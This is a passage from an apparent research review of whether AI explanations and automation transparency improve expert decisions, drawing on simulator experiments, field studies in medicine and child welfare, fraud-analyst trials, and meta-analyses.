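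*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. The first two compared a conventional display, which hid more of the activity of local control devices, with a more transparent version that showed this activity next to the components the devices controlled. The transparent version also had further displays for detail and, in the second experiment, spoken messages.

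According to Van de Merwe and colleagues' summary, operators using the transparent displays responded faster to upsets, noticed more process deviations, checked more of the system's information, achieved more of their goals and found the work less demanding. Their self-rated situation awareness didn't change in the first experiment. In the second, it was higher when spoken messages covered both what had failed and why than when they covered only what had failed or there were no messages. This gives some support to level 2 of the transparency model, although neither experiment was designed to test it.

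In the third experiment, the automation carried out the procedures for starting a cold reactor, while the crew watched and stepped in when something interrupted it. The transparent version added separate displays showing the current step, any alerts, the actions still to come and a record of what the automation had done. Without them, operators had to infer all this from the state of the plant.

The extra displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or goal achievement. Operators who had them noticed fewer deviations in the process and made fewer checks, the opposite of the results in the first two experiments. Fewer checks can be harmless if the display already shows what the operator would have checked. Airline pilots in a study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed also verified fewer of a planner's proposals when the planner was more transparent. But the reactor operators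 missed more deviations too, which is hard to explain as efficiency.

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers shouldn't assume that what works for components will also work for automation that acts as an agent. Skraaning and colleagues later cited a 2009 simulator experiment, very probably this one, to support their warning about overload and distraction. Van de Merwe and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The operators had to monitor both the plant and the agent, and the separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

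The third experiment used a different kind of automation from the others, had operators supervise instead of operate, and put the information on separate screens. Because all of these changed at once, the experiment can't show which difference mattered. If the separate screens were the problem, a designer could fix it by marking each step of the procedure beside the valve or pump it affects. That would help much less if the problem is that nobody can follow a plant and an agent at the same time.

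Lack of practice may also have played a part. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides on the 2009 study, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) note that the operators were unfamiliar with automation that controlled a whole plant. According to the slides, the researchers had expected crews to lose track of what the plant was doing when it ran itself. They found 17 probable cases in the recordings, but after experts had reviewed these, they concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. If the crews were already keeping up by watching the plant, an agent display had little to add and could still take up their time.

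These results are also older than readers might assume from their publication date. The laboratory in Halden, Norway, ran its full-scope experiments on transparency and automation between 1997 and 2010, according to *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024). The agent in the third experiment carried out procedures and did not learn from data, so its displays could show exactly what it was doing. With a neural network, there would be the further problem of whether the display faithfully represented what the network was doing. Halden's newer experiments test single operators in a compact simulator. They concentrate on failures in which the automation works as designed but the plant still goes wrong, for example when the automation continues toward its goal without detecting that a component has broken.

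### A ship that avoids collisions by itself

Ship navigators may soon have a job like the crew's in the third reactor experiment. On a ship that steers itself, a navigator would watch the system avoid other vessels and take over if the system made a bad decision. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, develops and tests displays for this role.

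Van de Merwe started with navigators rather than the three-level model. He observed and interviewed 11 of them to find out what they need to know to avoid a collision under the international rules, then worked on the displays with five. The displays follow the stages by which a person or machine gets from information to action. The earlier review sketches such a display for a collision-avoidance system. It would draw boxes around detected objects, label each object's type, mark the ones that pose a risk, and show the possible manoeuvres with the best one highlighted. A navigator could then see at which stage the system had gone wrong. If a fishing boat has no box, the system has missed it, and if it has a box but no warning, the system has misjudged the risk.

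In the final experiment, 34 navigators supervised the system with varying amounts of this information, in traffic of varying complexity. The amount of information affected their situation awareness and performance but not their mental workload. Van de Merwe concludes that insight into a system's reasoning is an important condition for safe supervision.

The workload result matters because critics usually object that such displays give people more to process. However, a questionnaire might miss a small increase in workload. The reactor operators in the third experiment also reported no extra workload, yet they noticed fewer deviations. People may shift their attention to the new display without feeling busier. To rule this out, an experiment has to count what operators fail to notice elsewhere.

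### What a few licensed operators can show

Licensed staff are scarce and expensive, and their employer has to take them off the roster to take part in a study. Only four of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used people with relevant experience, and in two of those the experts were car drivers. The differences between Hurter's experts and students suggest that researchers can't just replace professionals with trainees.

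Small groups can still be informative if each person works in every condition, because the researchers then compare a controller with herself and not with a colleague who may be better or stricter. With n people, an experiment has a good chance (about 80%) of detecting an average effect of roughly

2.8 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the effect, a measure of how much it varies from person to person. Suppose that an explanation changes controllers' agreement on a 100-point scale, and that s is 15 points. With 18 controllers, the number in the Italian part of MAHALO, the smallest effect the researchers could expect to find would be about ten points. A real shift of five points would usually go undetected, and finding it reliably would take about 70 controllers. MAHALO therefore makes a large overall benefit of explanation unlikely, but leaves room for a modest benefit or a modest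 harm. In reactor experiments n can be smaller still, since people who work as a crew influence one another and may have to count as one.

Rare errors are a bigger problem. Even if all 34 navigators in an experiment stopped a dangerous manoeuvre, the true rate of missing it could be as high as 8%, which no regulator would accept. At that rate, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no misses in 34 attempts. Simulator studies of this size can show that a display causes trouble, as the third reactor experiment did, but not that it is safe.

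Recruiting more participants also wouldn't show whether the results apply to other situations. MAHALO used two traffic situations, and its results differed between them and between the two countries. With 300 controllers, the researchers would have had very precise estimates for those two situations but would still have had to guess the effects in a third. They could test more situations by making each one shorter, and in the first phase they used scenarios of two and a half minutes at double speed. But the shorter and more numerous the scenarios are, the less they resemble the long, mostly uneventful shifts that simulators are meant to reproduce.

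## How professionals use explanations in real workplaces

At work, a professional can skip an explanation, ask a colleague instead, or look at the patient. Three field studies published in 2022 describe what people do with AI advice they have had for months or years. All three predate the common workplace use of language models that write out their reasons.

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, 2022) watched radiologists at a large US teaching hospital use AI tools for lung cancer, breast cancer and bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, 2022) visited a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that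 the child will later have to leave home. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, 2022) interviewed doctors and nurses about a system that warns of sepsis.

| | Radiologists | Hotline staff | Sepsis clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 radiologists | 9 call screeners, 4 supervisors | 13 doctors, 7 nurses |
| Evidence | Over 500 hours of observation in ten months, 33 interviews | About 37.5 hours of observation and interviews within two weeks | Interviews only, over seven months |
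| Explanation of each output | None | None | List of measurements, the most important starred |

Only the sepsis system explained its outputs. The other two studies show how professionals manage without an explanation.

### Explanations that go unread

To choose which measurements to star, the developers of the sepsis system replaced each of a patient's values with the population average and calculated how much the predicted risk changed. If replacing the blood pressure changed the risk a lot, for instance, blood pressure got a star.

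The clinicians didn't think that knowing the logic behind a particular alert would change their decision. None of them fully understood the model, and some thought it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. They said they had come to trust the system by seeing how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues or a head of department recommend it, and reading about how its developers had tested it.

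These are the clinicians' own accounts, and nobody recorded whether they looked at the stars. Their accounts do fit the eye-tracking results from the simulated ward, where unsafe advice didn't clearly make physicians look more at the explanations. The interviews may also make the system look better than it is. Henry had helped develop an earlier version of the risk score, one of the paper's affiliations is the company Bayesian Health, and clinicians who disliked the system may have been less willing to be interviewed.

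Usage records from five hospitals are firmer evidence that clinicians paid attention to the alerts themselves. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and sepsis was confirmed in 38% of those evaluated. Evidently, clinicians can respond to an AI's warnings, and reject many of them, without taking much interest in the explanations.

The radiologists wanted reasons for the AI tools' outputs. Those who assessed bone age kept asking which bones the tool used, because they gave more weight to some bones than others. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from technical publications that the algorithm could produce heatmaps, but the hospital's version didn't include them. One of the hospital's leaders in AI research thought users needed no explanation as long as a tool performed well.

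### Checking by other means

The radiologists made their own assessment before opening the AI's result, which disagreed with theirs in most of the cases the researchers observed. Their next step depended on the department.

When an AI tool circled a suspected nodule on a CT scan, lung specialists zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked up older scans. One radiologist checked three circles in places he had not marked himself, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Breast specialists, who each assessed over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on most of them, usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed it. Bone-age specialists looked at the same X-ray again and seldom changed their minds. Their tool gave ages such as "11 years 8 months", while their textbook had one reference image per year.

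This observed behaviour fits the verification account fairly well. Radiologists have more ways to check a circle on a CT scan than a number based on a single hand X-ray. But the departments differed in time pressure and in how much the radiologists thought the tool could add, so the type of image may not be the main reason. The researchers had no data on long-term patient outcomes, so they can't say whether the lung specialists' extra work led to better diagnoses.

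The sepsis clinicians said they checked alerts at the bedside. At their request, the system waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, so that they had something to verify. Waiting can delay the earliest warnings, which may be the most valuable but are the hardest to confirm by examining the patient.

The agency deliberately told the hotline staff little about how their tool worked, for fear that they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. The staff had to find out for themselves, by guessing scores before running the tool and discussing surprising ones with colleagues. Some also described leaving a family member out of the calculation, running it again and comparing the two scores, which amounts to making their own counterfactual explanation.

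Their conclusions were often but not always right. Many believed that every additional person in a report raised the score, but additional children lowered it. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect on the score, then added new allegations to a case and saw its score go up.

### What the model doesn't know

Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners used information from phone calls that the tool didn't have. A family might have a high score because of many earlier reports, but the screener might know that the parents were in a custody dispute and kept reporting each other. In another case, staff believed that a father's record had raised the score, although he was in jail and had no contact with the child. The researchers watched some of this reasoning and heard about other cases in interviews. They observed only 21 recommendations or decisions made with the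 tool, 14 of them by supervisors.

Records from the same hotline suggest that such knowledge helps. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) analysed past decisions and found that staff tended to override the score when it was wrong. The records couldn't show how staff recognised the errors, but given the later observations, they plausibly used outside knowledge. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that workers' decisions also had smaller racial disparities than the tool's recommendations. One worker in that study said that a prison sentence ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

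An explanation could make this kind of correction more accurate. A screener who wrongly thinks the tool ignores the type of allegation may adjust for it herself and count it twice. But a faithful explanation can also mislead. MIT LIDS's *Making machine learning more useful to high stakes decision makers* describes an interface that explains risk scores to child-welfare screeners. Three earlier reports of abuse could appear there as a reason for a lower score, because the average child in the database had more than three. The researchers worried that this would make screeners stop trusting a model that was working correctly. The wording "fewer earlier reports than average" would be clearer.

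### Answering for the decision

A supervisor who wanted to dismiss a case with a score of 18 or more had to override the tool and write down why. Staff knew that an analytics team discussed the number of overrides every month. Some said they occasionally followed the score against their own judgement because they didn't want to be accused of not using the tool.

This makes acceptance rates from workplaces hard to interpret. If staff accept more advice after an agency introduces explanations, the explanations may have convinced them, or may have made it harder to justify an override. The evidence for this pressure is the workers' own account, and nobody counted how often it changed a decision.

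Some staff wanted an explanation they could pass on. The caseworkers who investigate a family don't see the score, so a supervisor who sends them a case because of it can't easily tell them why. The bone-age specialists had a similar problem with the estimate "11 years 8 months", since they couldn't have said how they knew. However, an explanation that helps staff defend a decision may not help them make it.

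### Fraud analysts and real transactions

Observation can't establish whether an explanation caused a decision. If sepsis clinicians who studied the starred measurements had treated their patients better, they might just have been more careful. Two experiments with professional fraud analysts compared decisions made with and without explanations, using past transactions for which the researchers knew whether each transaction was fraudulent.

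*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested three analysts who review purchases for an online retailer. A model scores every purchase for fraud risk. The retailer's system automatically approves purchases with low scores and declines those with high scores, so the analysts mainly see the cases in between, where the model is least certain. They worked first with the transaction details alone, then also with the score, and finally also with the six inputs that had influenced the score most. Three feature attribution methods supplied these inputs: LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP) and TreeInterpreter.

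*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment in conditions closer to the analysts' job, with the same analysts and transactions they had not seen. Half of the purchases in the first experiment were fraudulent, but the second used the real rate of 15%. The analysts could now pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300.

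The second experiment also measured money. For an order of $100, Amarasinghe and colleagues put the cost of approving a fraud at $300 and the cost of declining a genuine customer at $80, because some customers pay another way and most come back. They valued a genuine order at $400, including the customer's later purchases. This gives

revenue lost = (3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of genuine orders declined) / (4 × value of all genuine orders)

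With these costs, accuracy is a poor measure of performance. An analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. But if all orders had the same value, she would lose 0.15 × 3 / (0.85 × 4) = 13% of the possible revenue, more than they lost in any condition. To maximise accuracy, she should decline an order only when the probability of fraud exceeds 50%, but to protect revenue, she should decline it once the probability exceeds 21%.

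| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
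| Score and random inputs | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant inputs | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first experiment, the score made the analysts less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that gain as statistically significant, but the 2021 paper reports that accuracy with explanations was not significantly higher than with the score alone.

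In the second experiment, the score made the analysts more accurate and much faster. It saved 28 seconds, about 22 of which came from analysts passing on fewer cases, because the times include ten minutes for every case passed on. Adding explanations brought no further improvement. None of them significantly changed accuracy or lost revenue compared with the score alone, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower.

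The explanations may even have done some harm. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the three real explanation methods. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so a drop of this size could be due to chance. But the analysts also declined significantly fewer purchases with two of the methods, so the explanations may have made them more lenient.

The last two rows of the table show placebo explanations. One listed inputs picked at random, and the other listed meaningless ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts rated this information as much poorer, but their results were about the same as with real explanations. Real explanations raised their confidence. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with an explanation, but they didn't pass on significantly fewer cases.

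In interviews afterwards, one analyst reported working faster by ignoring explanations that didn't make sense, while another described carefully checking explanations against the data. These accounts could explain both the lack of benefit and the lost time. The analysts also said they wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been for earlier transactions, and to see the important information in one window without scrolling.

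The two experiments differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which change reversed the effect of the score. By the second experiment, the analysts also had some practice with these explanations. The conditions came in a fixed order with the placebos last, and by then the analysts may have learned to ignore whatever appeared in that part of the screen. They also didn't get the feedback on their decisions that they would get at work, which might have helped them learn to use the explanations better. The study had only three analysts, although they were all the company had for this work.

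### Highlighting what the task requires

Some of the same researchers then looked at peer review, where conference organisers must match each submitted paper with a suitable reviewer. Software ranks the candidates by how similar their publications are to the paper. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a simplified version of this matching task with 271 online participants. Each participant read a summary of a news article and had up to three minutes to decide which of three articles it summarised, with a similarity score shown for each. In the 12 hard questions, all three articles covered the same subject and differed only in details.

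| Hard questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Similarity scores only | 46.6% |
| Scores and SHAP highlights | 35.2% |
| Scores and automatic summary highlights | 36.7% |
| Scores and passages similar in meaning to the summary | 58.6% |

All three differences from the first row were statistically significant. Participants with SHAP did barely better than the 33.3% they would have got by guessing or by always choosing the highest score. Participants were also about nine seconds faster per question with the matching passages than with scores alone. Yet in every group, most participants said the highlights had helped.

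One question shows why the results differed. The summary mentioned that a volcanic eruption had made rivers rise, and only the correct article contained this detail. SHAP, which marks the words that affected the similarity score, didn't make this passage stand out. The fourth method highlights the closest matches in the article for each sentence of the summary, so participants could see at once whether an article mentioned the rivers. This method doesn't explain how the software calculated its score, but it makes the answer much easier to check, which is what Fok and Weld think an explanation should do.

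Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, conclude from the fraud and matching studies that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making". That conclusion is too broad for one study of three analysts in one job and another of lay people doing a simplified task, especially as both tested mainly feature attribution. Their recommendation to design aids for a particular task has better support, but only from the simplified task. A conference organiser choosing a reviewer has to judge whether someone understands a method well enough to find its flaws, and similar sentences in two papers may be weak evidence of that.

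## What the pooled evidence shows

A study of three fraud analysts or 18 controllers is too small to settle whether explanations help experts in general, so researchers combine studies. A systematic review gathers every study that meets fixed criteria, and a meta-analysis also averages their results. The reviews of explanations seem to contradict one another, with one finding a benefit in five of 13 clinical studies and another in 23 of 34. Two meta-analyses by the same team also differ on whether explanations matter. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the underlying studies compared.

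### Counting studies for and against

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice. Thirteen of them measured how explanations affected performance, usually accuracy. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

This method, called vote counting, can mislead because small studies often miss real effects. If explanations always helped a little and each study had a 40% chance of detecting the benefit, about five of 13 studies would report an improvement and eight would find no significant effect. The evidence would look mixed even though explanations helped every time. But two of the studies found that explanations did harm, so the effect probably does vary. If explanations never had an effect, chance would produce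 a significant improvement in only about one study in 40, so five in 13 would be very surprising.

The five improvements provide very little evidence that explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice. One comes from the Johns Hopkins experiment with boxes and typical images, which had no group that saw the advice without an explanation. Another comes from the strep throat study, which used only correct advice. Jackson and colleagues attribute two more, including the one in the lung lesion experiment, to clinicians accepting more correct advice.

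The evidence for the opposite effect is also thin. Jackson and colleagues list three studies as showing that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. One of them, the Johns Hopkins experiment, couldn't have shown this because it had no condition without explanations. In another, the lung lesion experiment, the difference may well be due to chance.

Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI. Just three used language models, so the count provides little evidence about written rationales.

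### Help from the AI or from its explanation

The count in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* is more favourable. Among 34 studies that explicitly measured clinicians' decisions or accuracy, the reviewers classed 23 (68%) as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative. However, they accepted either AI without an explanation or no AI at all as the baseline. When the baseline is no AI, a study can be classed as positive because the AI's output helped clinicians, even if the explanation did not.

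For example, the reviewers cite the study of 35 neurosurgeons as a positive result because the surgeons were six points more accurate with the AI and its heatmap than alone. But almost all of that gain came when they saw the AI's prediction, before they saw the heatmap, as the reviewers acknowledge when they discuss the study's quality. The 68% therefore includes benefits from AI predictions as well as from explanations, so it isn't the success rate of explanations.

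The two reviews also cover different studies. Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 participants and rejected 222 papers for having too few. In the imaging review, the median study had ten clinicians, so most of its evidence would have been too small for the other review. The imaging reviewers rated only eight of their 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. As they describe them, three of these eight tested whether clinicians' diagnoses changed:

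- The neurosurgeons gained nothing significant from the heatmap.
- Twenty-eight clinicians diagnosing breast cancer were less accurate with more detailed explanations than with the simplest AI advice.
- Forty-five emergency physicians who used an accurate AI with heatmaps during their normal work did not change their diagnoses.

The last result doesn't show what effect the heatmap had on its own, because the AI as a whole made no difference. Still, none of the three studies found that explanations improved diagnosis.

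The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of baseline. A review that pooled ratings of usefulness would reach a much more favorable conclusion than one that pooled errors caught. In the imaging review, clinicians considered explanations useful in 20 of the 22 studies that measured this. Trust rose in 24 of 33 studies, which the reviewers counted as positive. But only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations reduced uncritical acceptance of wrong advice, and two found that they did.

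Higher trust isn't always an improvement. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust, and they consider that effect desirable. Both studies would count against explanations in a table of effects on trust.

Reviewers can also be too harsh. The imaging review counts the Pavia study of COVID-19 patients as a negative result for safety because clinicians agreed with so many of the AI's predictions, but the study had no condition without explanations to compare against.

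### Which kind of explanation does best

Jackson and colleagues conclude that local explanations, which cover single cases, work better than global ones. They base this on two studies. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, boxes helped only when the advice was correct. The other study measured how often ear, nose and throat doctors agreed with the AI, but more agreement is a benefit only if the AI is right. Two further studies compared different kinds of local explanation and found no difference in performance.

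The imaging reviewers favour examples and explanations that use medical concepts over heatmaps. Their strongest evidence for examples is an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. The counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts. The evidence from clinicians is much smaller. In one study, 16 readers improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases.

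Research on prostate scans allows a comparison within one specialty. Ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places, and a companion study found no improvement in lesion detection. In a separate study, seven radiologists who used interactive explanations based on medical concepts scored the scans more accurately. The studies had different designs, so the advantage could come from the interaction, the AI or the choice of cases. These results are a good reason to compare the two kinds of explanation directly, which is still rarely done in this field.

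### Averaging the effects

Meta-analyses avoid some problems of vote counting by measuring the size of each effect. The two by Vaccaro's team use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If doctors' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of about five points.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference. The gain over people alone was 0.62 in conditions with an explanation and 0.65 in those without.

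Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. Their results only partly support this advice, because explanations could still have a modest benefit. Going by the confidence intervals of the two averages, and treating the averages as independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.20 in favour of no explanation to 0.14 in favour of giving one. Vaccaro and colleagues also suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to check.

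*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's follow-up, covers only generative AI. AI agents search for new papers, decide which to include, extract the results and rerun the analysis on a schedule, with little human involvement. The October 2026 version has 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The overall pattern is the same as before, with augmentation of 0.53 and synergy of −0.35, though the synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. This time, augmentation was greater when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

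The effects behind these averages vary widely. In the 2024 analysis, the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.63 around the average augmentation of 0.64. If they follow a bell curve, about 95% lie between −0.6 and 1.9, from clear harm to a very large benefit. A hospital therefore can't predict from the average how a particular tool will affect its radiologists.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes studies of different groups harder to compare. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by five points for both novices and specialists, but the standard deviation of scores is ten for novices and five for specialists. Then g is 0.5 for the novices and 1.0 for the specialists, even though the gain is the same.

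### Why the difference doesn't show that explanations helped

A difference this large would seldom arise by chance if explanations were unrelated to augmentation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) tested several characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. That may not matter much here, since even a strict correction for 25 tests would raise the p-value only to 0.05.

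The bigger problem is that experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways besides the explanations. Both meta-analyses calculated augmentation by comparing people who had AI with people who didn't, then tested whether augmentation was larger in studies with explanations. Neither pooled direct comparisons between explained and unexplained advice.

An invented example shows how a difference can appear even if explanations do nothing. Suppose that AI produces a gain of 0.7 in decision tasks and 0.3 in creative tasks, with or without an explanation. Of the experiments with explanations, 80% involve decisions, compared with 40% of the others. The average gains are then

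with explanations: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

without explanations: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46

Explanations seem to add 0.16, but the whole difference comes from the choice of tasks.

In the 2026 analysis, augmentation was greater when the AI was better than people at the task, and smaller among crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay. If researchers who included explanations also tended to use stronger AI or recruit fewer crowdworkers, that could explain some or all of the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and say they don't establish causes.

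The same weakness affects the earlier finding of no difference. Researchers may have added explanations mainly to tasks on which people used AI poorly, which could have hidden a real benefit in the average. The two meta-analyses also cover different technology and almost entirely different studies, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Explanations from language models might help more than earlier kinds did, but neither analysis can show this.

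A more informative meta-analysis would include only experiments that gave the same advice with and without an explanation, calculate g for that comparison, and average the results. Differences in task, participants and AI would then largely cancel out within each experiment. For expert users, it would also need separate averages for correct and incorrect advice.

### Small studies with large effects

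To be statistically significant, a difference has to reach a g of about 0.9 in an experiment with ten people per group, but only about 0.3 with 100 per group. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to overestimate effects.

Both of Vaccaro's meta-analyses found signs of this for augmentation, but not for synergy. In the 2026 analysis, smaller experiments reported larger gains from AI. A standard method for estimating how many studies are missing found none, although Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this doesn't fully resolve the concern. Small experiments could also have larger effects because their researchers tailored the tool more carefully to a few specialists.

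This matters particularly for research on experts, because they are hard to recruit. Jackson and colleagues excluded small studies, which removed many unstable results but also much of the work on specialists. When a review includes small studies, as the imaging review did, the results of a few clinicians can determine whether a study counts as positive.

### Transparency for operators

Reviews of research on operators disagree in a similar way. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found a general trend towards better performance and situation awareness, without extra workload, when people supervised automation or responded to its proposals. They summarised the results but did not average the effects.

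Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, did calculate averages. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, reports their results for adding or increasing transparency:

| Effect size | Routine work | When automation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.72 | 1.12 |
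| Dependence on the automation | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency reduced errors whether or not the automation failed, but by less than half as much when it failed, which is when operators most need help. Dependence also rose most when the automation failed. That could be a warning sign, but Short doesn't explain how Sargent and colleagues measured dependence after a failure, so the increase may not mean that people followed faulty automation.

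Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. With so few studies, there could still be a real benefit. Bhaskara (2017) had earlier reviewed five experiments in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* and found that showing a system's reasoning generally helped, but that further information worsened performance in some cases.

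Short, by contrast, mentions no study in which more transparency significantly reduced accuracy. Both statements may be true if Bhaskara's "performance" includes more than accuracy. For example, a count of correct responses to advice might not show that reactor crews noticed fewer deviations with an agent display.

Researchers can also omit what was compared when they cite one another. Short cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues as evidence that AI explanations improve performance, but doesn't say whether the comparison was with AI advice without explanations or with no AI.

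### What each synthesis can support

| Synthesis | Population | Comparison | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | Health professionals, at least 30 per study | Mostly explained and unexplained advice; at least one study compared only explanations | Effects on clinicians' performance are inconsistent |
| The imaging review | Clinicians using medical images, median of ten per study | Explained advice with either unexplained advice or no AI | Clinicians often like explanations; evidence of better decisions is weaker |
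| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | Experts and lay people, mostly with non-generative AI | People with AI and people alone, then studies with and without explanations | AI help improves performance on average; the effect of explanations is unclear |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | Users of generative AI in many fields | Same as in 2024 | AI help improves performance on average; explanations are associated with larger gains |
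| Van de Merwe and colleagues | Mostly people without relevant professional experience | Different amounts of transparency | Transparency often helps, depending on the task and display |
| Sargent and colleagues | Users of automation, in routine work and after failures | More and less transparency | Fewer errors on average, with a smaller reduction after failures |
| Rajabiyazdi | Participants in ten transparency studies | Effect of a transparency intervention | An average benefit is possible but not established |
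| Bhaskara | Participants in five experiments with autonomous systems | Different levels of transparency | Showing reasoning can help, and adding more can hurt |

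## When findings from one field hold in another

Few hospitals or control centres will find a study of their own system with their own staff, so they have to rely on results from elsewhere, as regulators do. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues say in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust* that much of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on human factors comes from research in other fields, such as aviation and defence. Their two simulator studies suggest why a regulator might want evidence from its own field. More automation did not consistently reduce workload in a simulated reactor control room. In some scenarios, people reported a higher workload when the automation went ahead unless they objected than when it waited for their consent.

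A finding about explanations may not carry over if the task, the users or the AI's reliability differ. A new generation of AI can also change what the explanation is for.

### The same explanation on a different task

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four types of explanation on two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 predicted whether an area's main trees were spruce or fir. Everyone made 32 predictions, first alone and then after seeing the AI's prediction. Some saw no explanation. Each of the others saw either how much each input mattered to the model in general, how much each input contributed to the specific prediction, similar cases, or a counterfactual. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

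Wang and Yin wanted explanations to help people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. On the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these. On the reoffending task, showing how much each input contributed to the prediction met more of these goals. Wang and Yin found no sign that counterfactuals improved the match between trust and reliability, even though counterfactuals supposedly resemble the way people explain their own decisions. A longer study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that the advantage of showing contributions also held for a more complex model.

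Knowledge of the subject could explain the difference. Someone who reads that five earlier arrests raised a defendant's risk can judge whether that makes sense, but few people can judge an explanation based on a forest's altitude. However, the participants only believed they knew more about reoffending. They weren't judges or probation officers, and the two tasks also differed in other ways. The study is therefore good evidence that the task matters, but weaker evidence that expertise is the reason.

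*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference between tasks. The participants were university students, and the AI answered 60% of questions correctly. In one experiment, 100 students tried to choose the pattern that completed a grid. They were right 24.6% of the time alone and 53.5% to 60.5% of the time with the AI's answer. Adding written reasons, a heatmap or the probability of each option made no significant difference.

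In another experiment, 80 students answered logic questions from the entrance test for US law schools:

| Students saw | Accuracy | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice replaced with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and reasons written by experts | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
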